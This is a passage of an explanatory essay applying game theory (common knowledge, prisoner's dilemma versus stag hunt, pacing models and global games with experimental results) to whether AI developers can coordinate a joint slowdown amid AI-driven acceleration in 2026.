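# Ambiguous evidence, common knowledge and joint slowdowns of AI development

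## What the problem is and the terms it needs

AI companies use their existing AI systems to help build the next ones, by having them write code, run experiments and check results. As these systems take over more of the work, AI progress may speed up, which would leave people less time to find out whether each new system is safe. Many who work on AI, including the heads of the leading companies, say that development should slow down if that happens. But a company or country that slows down alone is the only one to lose ground, so each waits to see what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its old questions is how a group can act together when each member has only part of the evidence and cannot be sure what the others believe.

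A joint slowdown had become a practical question by late 2026. In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to back an international way of slowing development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI, and that developers must slow the pace. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit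 the brakes*).

AI development continued after Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on 9 November. In early December, the blogger Zvi (2026) named GPT 6.2 Astra in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model, meaning the most capable model at the time.

Anthropic showed some restraint. It delayed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei, its CEO, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay.

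### Acceleration and slowdown

AI-driven acceleration means AI progress getting faster because AI systems do more of the work of developing AI. Progress can also speed up because companies buy more computing power or researchers find a better method, but neither would reinforce itself in the same way.

Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term in this strict sense and adds "We are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei applied the same term to the speed-up already under way and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible because they use the term in different senses. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that companies also define it differently. Some count any contribution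 of AI to improving a model, while others count only fully autonomous work. The same article gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's model research and development, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. That is evidence of AI-driven acceleration, or at least of its likely cause, but it is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

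A slowdown means deliberately developing frontier AI below the fastest feasible pace. It can range from a mild delay to a complete pause. Racing means developing it at full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slowdown that stops short of one. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, seems to want something different. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. A company that did only this would still be racing, because it could keep using the withheld model to build the next one.

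### Who can see what

Developers have the best evidence, but each has it only about itself. Anthropic's staff know how their unreleased models score and how much work they hand to Claude, but Anthropic and OpenAI lack this information about each other. Even a developer's evidence about itself is hard to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much.

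A monitor is a body, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, that assesses and reports on AI-driven acceleration. Some monitors use only public material, as the research organisation Epoch AI did in April 2026. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So the public record showed a speed-up without showing that AI labour had caused it.

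Other monitors are given access to a company, but they depend on that company for what they see and what they may publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, mostly thanks to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish's defence is that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. This is a fair point, and the evidence that would best convince a rival of the danger may also help the rival to race.

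Governments hold the strongest powers, but policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies, as McCandlish concedes. They must also guess at one another's intentions. President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. One government can treat a warning as evidence of danger while another sees it as an attempt to gain an advantage.

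### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Game theorists call a piece of evidence a signal and treat it as the truth plus some error. A private signal is one that only one party sees, such as the test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. A signal is public when everyone sees it and knows that everyone else sees it, and a widely read report comes close to this. METR's November assessment falls between the two because everyone can read the estimate, but only METR and Anthropic can examine most of what supports it.

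The second half of the definition of a public signal, that all know that all see it, matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a surveyor writes privately to each of ten tenants in a building to say that the boiler is unsafe. Each would withhold the rent in protest if the others did, but the landlord could easily evict one tenant who tried it alone. The danger is now mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it. But no tenant knows whether the neighbours know, so each pays the rent. Suppose next that each learns, again privately, that all ten received the letter. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, but a careful tenant may still wonder whether the neighbours realise this, and therefore whether they will expect a protest. If the surveyor instead reads the same letter aloud at a tenants' meeting, these doubts don't arise. The danger becomes common knowledge, which means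 that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

David Lewis brought this idea into modern philosophy in *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how people keep to conventions that nobody need ever have agreed on, such as driving on one side of the road. Each driver keeps right because she expects others to, and they do so because they expect it of her. Lewis based these expectations on a state of affairs in plain view, which gives everyone reason to believe a fact and also reason to believe that everyone else has the same reason. People need only share this basis, without working through the endless series of thoughts about each other's thoughts that would follow from it.

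The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). He described what a person knows by sorting all possible states of the world into cells, each holding states that the person cannot tell apart. The person knows a fact if it is true in every state of the cell that contains the actual one.

Suppose, for example, that acceleration has four possible levels, where level 1 is none. Developer A can recognise levels 1 and 4 but cannot tell 2 from 3, so A's cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. Developer B has coarser data, with cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the true level is 4, both developers know that there is acceleration, because both can rule out level 1. Each also knows that the other knows. But B cannot rule out level 3. At level 3, A could not rule out level 2, and at level 2, B could not rule out level 1. So B cannot be sure that A knows that B knows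 there is acceleration.

On Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge when no chain of this kind, of any length, leads from the actual state to one where the fact is false. (In his terms, the fact must hold throughout the cell containing the actual state, in the finest sorting that is at least as coarse as each person's own.) Here a chain runs from level 4 down to level 1, so common knowledge fails.

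Suppose a monitor now announces, in front of both developers, that the level is above 1. Both already knew this, but the announcement publicly rules out level 1, so no chain can reach it and the acceleration becomes common knowledge. A public statement can therefore matter even when every listener already knew what it says.

### Two games with the same complaint

Whether common knowledge would help depends on what the developers want. The two tables below give invented payoffs for developers A and B. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better. The tables differ only in the payoff to a developer that races while the other slows.

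Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same payoffs apply to B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both slowed. As long as these payoffs hold, no announcement about what either side believes or intends can change this.

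Stag hunt:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A now prefers to slow if B slows (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so A should slow only if *p* is at least two thirds. Two developers who each put the chance at a half will both race, although each would prefer that both slowed.

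In the stag hunt, slowing is also a strategic complement, meaning that each player gains more from slowing when the other slows too. When B switches from racing to slowing, A's gain from slowing rises from −2 to +1. In the prisoner's dilemma it also rises, but only from −2 to −1, so it stays negative. Complementarity gives each side a reason to care what the other will do, but shared expectations can produce a slowdown only if the gain also becomes positive.

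Commentators mostly described the events of 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called the situation a classic case. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, did so more cautiously, but added that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such an assurance would give a developer no reason to slow down, because it would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow. Martin's description is closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if assured that the other will. Some game theorists call it the assurance game for this reason.

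Public statements cannot settle whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A chief executive in a stag hunt will say "we would slow down if the others did" because it is true, but one in a prisoner's dilemma may say it because there is no penalty for saying it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that he did not think Anthropic's June appeal was a genuine call to slow down. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that a refusal would expose the September appeal as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies themselves. A refusal would be weaker evidence than Sacks suggests, because a developer in a stag hunt would also refuse to go first.

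Evidence about acceleration matters because it affects the number that differs between the two tables. If acceleration is mild, a developer who races ahead of a cautious rival wins the market, and a payoff of 5 may be about right. If it is dangerous, that developer may build something it cannot control, and the payoff falls to 3 or less. Even if A's private evidence convinces it of the danger, A still has to consider whether B's evidence points the same way and whether B expects A to have drawn the same conclusion. Both developers can therefore privately prefer to slow down together and still keep racing.

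The first step from scattered evidence to a joint slowdown is to work out which strategic game the developers are in, and whether doubt about the danger or about one another holds them back. Someone then has to choose an indicator of acceleration, have outsiders check it, and announce the result so that everyone knows that everyone has heard it. Governments can then decide whether to declare an emergency, and developers and governments can tie commitments to the indicator.

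## Check first whether shared knowledge could change what developers do

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in the payoff tables differ only in what a developer gets by racing while its rival slows. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) break that payoff into parts. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most mental work. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both take the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, conflict and loss of control.

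Suppose both countries are on the baseline path. A country that switches to racing raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the loss c. If the gain exceeds c, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a stag hunt. With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 12, so the game becomes a stag hunt when c exceeds 12.

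If the rival has already accelerated, both countries suffer the harm c anyway, and switching to acceleration gains 12 without adding to that harm. So in this model racing is always the best reply to racing, however large the danger. This result depends on the assumption that one country's acceleration causes all of the harm and a second country's adds none, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that further work could change.

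In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. AI-driven acceleration would make cooperation harder to sustain, because a country that expects AGI soon has few future rounds to lose.

### When racing and pacing are both stable

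In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed instead of one of two paths. Speeds range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm can change its speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

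There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at random, at a yearly rate called the hazard, which stays level or rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate a, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a rate b, where a is larger than b. The firms care only about these profits, which they discount at a yearly rate r.

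Two firms that are level at the threshold can race, or they can pace, which means moving at speed g so that capability never outruns safety. The simplest case to work through is a constant hazard h above the threshold. If both pace, profits grow at g(a − b) a year without risk, and the stream is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) per unit of today's profit. If both race, profits grow at a − b but may end at any moment, so the stream is worth 1/(r + h − (a − b)). Pacing is worth at least as much when

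h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.04, the cutoff is 0.02 a year, whatever the discount rate. Racing together raises profits by 4 percent a year and pacing raises them by 2 percent, so the firms should pace only if racing carries at least a 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything.

This calculation compares two joint outcomes. It doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm might gain by racing while the other paces, so the comparison also has to include the payoff from doing that.

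In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, the condition for an equilibrium is the same, but only because each firm sees the other's capability immediately. If one firm starts racing, its rival does too at once, so the first firm gets only the joint-racing payoff. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at least 0.02.

But racing can also be an equilibrium at the same hazard. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from 1 to g, it avoids the hazard for a while but loses (1 − g)a in profit growth and gets nothing back from the rival. So the leader slows only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.06, that threshold is 0.05 a year.

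| Yearly hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.02 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.02 to 0.05 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 0.05 | Pacing only |

(For a hazard that rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. "Only" refers to these two patterns of behaviour, since they do not rule out every mixture of the two.)

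Below 0.02, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and telling each firm that the other is willing to pace would achieve nothing. The people who would suffer in a disaster might object, but their losses don't affect the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took some of those losses into account.

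Between 0.02 and 0.05, both firms do better by pacing, but whether they pace depends on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing. It would have gotten 0.3448 by racing from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but the leader will not slow down if it expects the rival to keep racing. It will slow down if it expects the rival to pace after catching up.

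Above 0.05, a leader would slow down even against a rival that always races, so expectations and any announcement about them no longer matter much.

The danger can be put on a scale, θ, where a joint slowdown becomes worthwhile at 0 and slowing alone becomes worthwhile at 1. In the example, a hazard of 0.02 is θ = 0, 0.035 is θ = 0.5, and 0.05 is θ = 1. Evidence that the hazard is higher than the firms thought can move them up this scale. Knowledge about each other's intentions can change the outcome only when θ is between 0 and 1. The distance between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)b, so the more the firms damage each other's profits, the wider the range of danger in which expectations can affect the outcome.

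Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms lose less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.008 and 0.02, and a hazard of 0.03, which previously allowed either outcome, is now enough to make a leader slow down unilaterally. If capability is already far above the threshold, though, firms race on even under the strategy that would have had them pace earlier, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued risk.

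The figure of 0.04 is only an illustration, and the lower cutoff is proportional to it. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, a − b would be about 0.69 and the cutoff about 0.35. The model can't treat such growth as permanent unless the firms discount the future even faster, but the example still shows that firms that care only about profit would need to see an enormous danger before pacing appealed to them in a market growing that fast. Nobody has estimated a, b and the hazard for real AI companies. These companies are plausibly in the range where expectations determine the outcome, but that is still an assumption.

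### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. In this version, only deployed models produce profit and risk, and a firm learns of its rival's progress only after the lag. A firm could promise to pace, race in secret throughout the lag, and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival could respond.

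When the hazard is too low for pacing to be worthwhile, the lag makes no difference. When the hazard is at or above (1 − g)a, pacing remains an equilibrium at any lag, although racing is also always an equilibrium when there is a lag. Between those levels, if the hazard also stays below (1 − g)a however far capability runs ahead, pacing remains an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. With the figures used above and a discount rate of 10 percent, their formula gives a maximum lag of about five months for a hazard of 0.021 and a little over two years for 0.025. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to justify pacing.

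If the lag is longer than the tolerable limit, both firms would still prefer joint pacing, but each would gain by secretly breaking away. Secrecy turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so assurances wouldn't help, but shortening the lag might. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator, such as METR, inside each company to report on models before release. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was a step towards this, but Anthropic's redactions limit how much a rival can learn from it.

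The assumption that internal models can't cause a disaster probably makes secret racing look too attractive. If they can, for instance while building their successors, a firm that races in secret takes on the risk immediately but earns the profit only later.

### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports the opposite advice about openness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses once how much safety to apply, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another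 team's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

For two teams with μ = 2 and the highest enmity, e = 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, and a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. When they know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

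Armstrong and colleagues point out that even in their model, openness can lower the risk when capability and enmity are low. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams' capabilities are public. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, but a company that tests its own models can hardly return to that condition.

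The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how strong a rival is and then make a single choice, to which nobody can respond. If the rival is close, the information only adds to the temptation to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what a rival is doing while there is still time to respond, and they keep pacing because they expect rivals to respond to them. The prize also matters, because the slightest lead wins everything in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's both firms keep earning and a small lead earns slightly more.

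Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, test how much depends on that prize. They keep the single choice of safety but add luck, and a number m sets how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are published, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut safety to get ahead. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public information is riskier only when m is above 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 (on a scale where full safety lowers performance by 1) wins about 65 percent of the time. Openness about capabilities can therefore do harm in races well short of winner-take-all, but only if a lead counts for a lot.

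Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the United States, which could not check and believed it was behind, built its own rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration in a close race, and it led the United States to speed up a satellite programme that Eisenhower had given low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, with one for each combination of a large or small gap and private or public information. The cases fit the model, but because they were chosen this way, they don't show how often openness slows a race.

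Information about conduct can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can each stop permanently. Each learns of the other's stop after a delay, and each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. Where each firm would always prefer to stop if the other did, both race until disaster strikes if trust is low. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon see its rival stop may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Once detection is fast enough, immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

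For AI, this means the content of a disclosure matters more than the amount. Evidence that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace gives others a reason to do the same, but evidence that it is two months ahead may provoke them, especially if AI-driven acceleration lets a small lead grow into a large one. A report that a company's AI has doubled its research speed contains both kinds of evidence, and it is also evidence about the danger itself. None of these models covers evidence about the danger, because their players already know how risk depends on what they do.

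### Could the leaders simply agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run four of the companies in the race, all say that AI poses a huge risk. Grace questions whether, if they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, they would really fail to bring in the other people they need or to work out how to check compliance. Those people must include China's leader, but he too has interests and can be talked to. These unusually capable people seem to her not to have tried very hard.

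What they say gives this some support. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Development continued after rivals endorsed his September essay. This doesn't refute Grace, since endorsing an essay is much less than negotiating a pause, but it does show that public agreement isn't enough.

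One of several readers who replied to her under a copy of the post, *An easy coordination problem*, argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their power only as long as their companies make progress in AI. A chief executive who agreed to stop might soon be replaced by one who wouldn't. This is a serious practical obstacle, but a pause that covered every company would reduce it, because investors would have no faster rival to turn to.

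Another reader's reply questions whether the leaders want a mutual pause at all. If a company believes its own safety methods work, it sees a race among careful developers as a contest for power. If it also believes a particular rival would build something uncontrollable, it has a reason to stay ahead of that rival even at considerable risk. Grace's argument assumes that the leaders already want to stop together, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on how far ahead the frontier is, not on who is leading. A developer that thinks AI is dangerous in its rivals' hands but safe in its own rejects Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. Proof that AI-driven acceleration is under way could make such a developer race harder, unless it also convinced the developer that its own methods might fail.

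## Why noisy private evidence sets the bar for slowing down too high

In the models above, developers know exactly how dangerous racing is. Real developers each have to estimate the danger from their own evidence, and even a very small private error in those estimates changes the outcome of a stag hunt.

A global game is a coordination game in which each player observes the danger level, θ, with a small private error. Suppose that n developers decide simultaneously whether to slow down. A developer that slows gains θ relative to racing if at least k developers, including itself, slow down, where k is the quorum. If fewer do, it gains θ − 1, which is a loss whenever θ is below 1.

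The stag hunt in the payoff table is an example with two developers and a quorum of two. A gains 1 by slowing if B slows and loses 2 if B races. Dividing both by 3, the difference between them, gives a gain of one third or a loss of two thirds, so θ is one third. If that value were common knowledge, both slowing and both racing would be stable, but only one of them remains stable when each developer observes θ with a private error.

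### How racing spreads up the scale

Suppose two developers must both slow down, and the errors in their readings of θ follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that they start with a flat prior, meaning they think every value of θ equally likely before seeing any evidence. Each developer's best estimate of θ is then its own reading.

A developer with a reading below 0 does best to race even if it is sure its rival will slow, and one with a reading above 1 does best to slow even if it is sure its rival will race. Between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what the developer expects its rival to do.

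For a developer with a reading of 0.1, the evidence suggests that a joint slowdown is worthwhile. But there is a 24 percent chance that the rival's reading is below 0, in which case the rival will race. So even if the rival slows at every reading above 0, slowing brings this developer an average loss of 0.14 (0.1 − 0.24). The same calculation rules out slowing at any reading below about 0.15.

The rival can work this out too, so both now race at readings below 0.15. A developer with a reading of 0.2 must then allow for a 36 percent chance that its rival's reading is below 0.15, so it races as well. The same reasoning also applies downwards from a reading of 1, at which a developer will slow because its rival's reading might be so high that the rival slows regardless.

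| Step | A developer races below | A developer slows above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the steps continue, the two columns meet at 0.5. The only strategy left for each developer is to slow down if its reading is above 0.5 and race if it is below.

More accurate evidence doesn't change this. If the errors are ten times smaller, the second step reaches only 0.03 instead of 0.15, but more steps follow and they still end at 0.5. Suppose the errors are that small and θ is 0.45. Both developers are practically certain that a joint slowdown would be worthwhile and that the other thinks so too. But a developer whose estimate of θ is 0.45 can't rule out that its rival's estimate is 0.43, a rival at 0.43 can't rule out 0.41, and so on down to a developer who would race whatever happened. Aumann's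 definition of common knowledge involves the same kind of chain, which is why nearly exact private evidence is very different from common knowledge.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved this result for games with two players and two actions. As the errors shrink to zero, players choose the risk-dominant action, which in a symmetric game is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to take either action. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to speculative attacks on currencies, which succeed only if enough traders join in. Their survey *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000; published in 2003) uses the same payoffs of θ and θ − 1 and extends the result to many players.

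### The threshold formula

With more than two developers, the threshold depends on how their readings rank. If every developer slows when its reading is above t, then a developer whose reading is exactly t must be indifferent between slowing and racing, since otherwise t would not be the threshold. The other developers that slow are those with higher readings.

The developer doesn't know whether its own reading is too high or too low, and under a flat prior the reading itself is no evidence either way. Its reading is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or any rank in between. So it must treat every number of others slowing, from 0 to n − 1, as equally likely, each with probability 1/n.

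The slowdown falls short if fewer than k − 1 others join. That covers the numbers from 0 to k − 2, which are k − 1 of the n possibilities. The developer's average gain from slowing is therefore t − (k − 1)/n, and it is indifferent when

t = (k − 1)/n.

For two developers who must both slow down, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If there are five and all must slow down, the attempt succeeds only when all four others join, which is one of five equally likely outcomes, so the threshold is 0.8. If three of the five are enough, the attempt fails only when at most one other developer joins, so the threshold is 0.4.

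Morris and Shin show that executives can reach the same choice without endless steps of elimination if they estimate θ, treat every possible level of participation as equally likely, and pick the better action. Someone with no idea what the others will do might well reason this way.

Between 0 and the threshold, a joint slowdown would benefit every developer and doesn't happen. With five developers who must all slow and a θ of 0.6, each gives up 0.6 by racing, however good its evidence. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, a threshold of 0.5 would mean that two firms race until the yearly hazard reaches about 3.5 percent, although pacing together pays from 2 percent. (This is only a rough translation, because profits in their model don't follow the simple payoffs used here.)

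Even when θ is above the threshold, errors in the developers' evidence can make a slowdown fail. If all five must slow, θ is 0.85 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, each developer has an 84 percent chance of slowing. All five slow only 42 percent of the time, and otherwise any that slow do so for nothing.

Requiring only three of the five developers to slow down, instead of all five, halves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, whereas adding a sixth developer whose cooperation is also essential raises it only to 0.83. But governments and companies can't simply choose a low quorum, because a slowdown by three is worth little if any one of the five could build a dangerous system alone. The formula leaves out free riding, the temptation to race while enough others slow down.

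### What people do in experiments

Experiments support the idea of a threshold better than they support its predicted level. In the experiment reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played 16 rounds of ten decisions each. In each decision, a student chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 units and a risky option, which corresponds to slowing down. The risky option paid a random amount Y between 10 and 90 if enough of the 15 chose it, and nothing otherwise. The required number fell as Y rose, and the experimenters also varied how high it was overall. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each student got a private reading of Y that could be wrong by up to 10 units.

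More than 90 percent of the students used a threshold, switching from the safe option to the risky one once Y was high enough. Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, gives the average values of Y at which the groups began to succeed:

| Safe payment | Number required | Joint action pays from | Predicted, private readings | Observed, private readings | Observed, Y public |
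|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lower | 20 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 26.7 |
| 20 | Higher | 20 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| 50 | Lower | 50 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| 50 | Higher | 50 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

With private readings, the students always began cooperating later than was best for them, but usually earlier than the theory predicts. Private readings raised the threshold for cooperating by only 3.6 units compared with public ones. Requiring more participants clearly raised the threshold when the safe payment was 20 but not when it was 50, so the evidence that the quorum matters is mixed.

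Two other results are less encouraging for a slowdown that needs everyone. No group settled on an outcome that required more than 12 of its 15 members. In the one session that combined private readings with high stakes, the thresholds were 56.0 and 62.7, up from 41.8 and 54.0 in the ordinary sessions with the same rules. Heinemann attributes this to risk aversion. A single session is weak evidence, but AI developers have far more to lose than students in an ordinary session.

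Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, tested how the accuracy of private evidence affects cooperation. They matched 202 New York University students in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 units and returned θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, it succeeded only if both students chose it. When θ was above 100, one student was enough. Joint action was therefore profitable when θ was above 18, while the risk-dominant threshold was 36.

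The prior in this experiment wasn't flat. Values of θ averaged 50, so a student with a poor reading had reason to expect a good result anyway. The theory therefore predicts low thresholds when readings are inaccurate and a rise towards 36 as they improve. The students did something quite different:

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
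| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 0 (θ known exactly) | Several possible | 22.1 |

More than 77 percent of the students set their threshold at 18, the best value for both players, when they knew θ exactly. When their information about θ had an error of 1, they earned an average of 34.5 units a round, compared with the 23.6 the theory predicted.

To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked 58 of the 202 students what they believed. Most estimated θ fairly well, but they were too optimistic about whether their partner would take the risk when readings were accurate, and too pessimistic when readings were inaccurate. Their uncertainty about θ seems to have made them less sure of each other.

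This weakens the claim that the bar for slowing down stays too high even when developers' private evidence is nearly exact. Students with nearly exact readings cooperated much more readily than the theory predicts, at least in pairs. But developers' evidence about AI-driven acceleration is far from exact, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey showed. The sessions with larger errors are therefore a closer comparison, and in those the students waited until θ was about twice the level at which cooperation became worthwhile. If developers behave the same way, more accurate measurement could help even if the results stay private, contrary to the theory.

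### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

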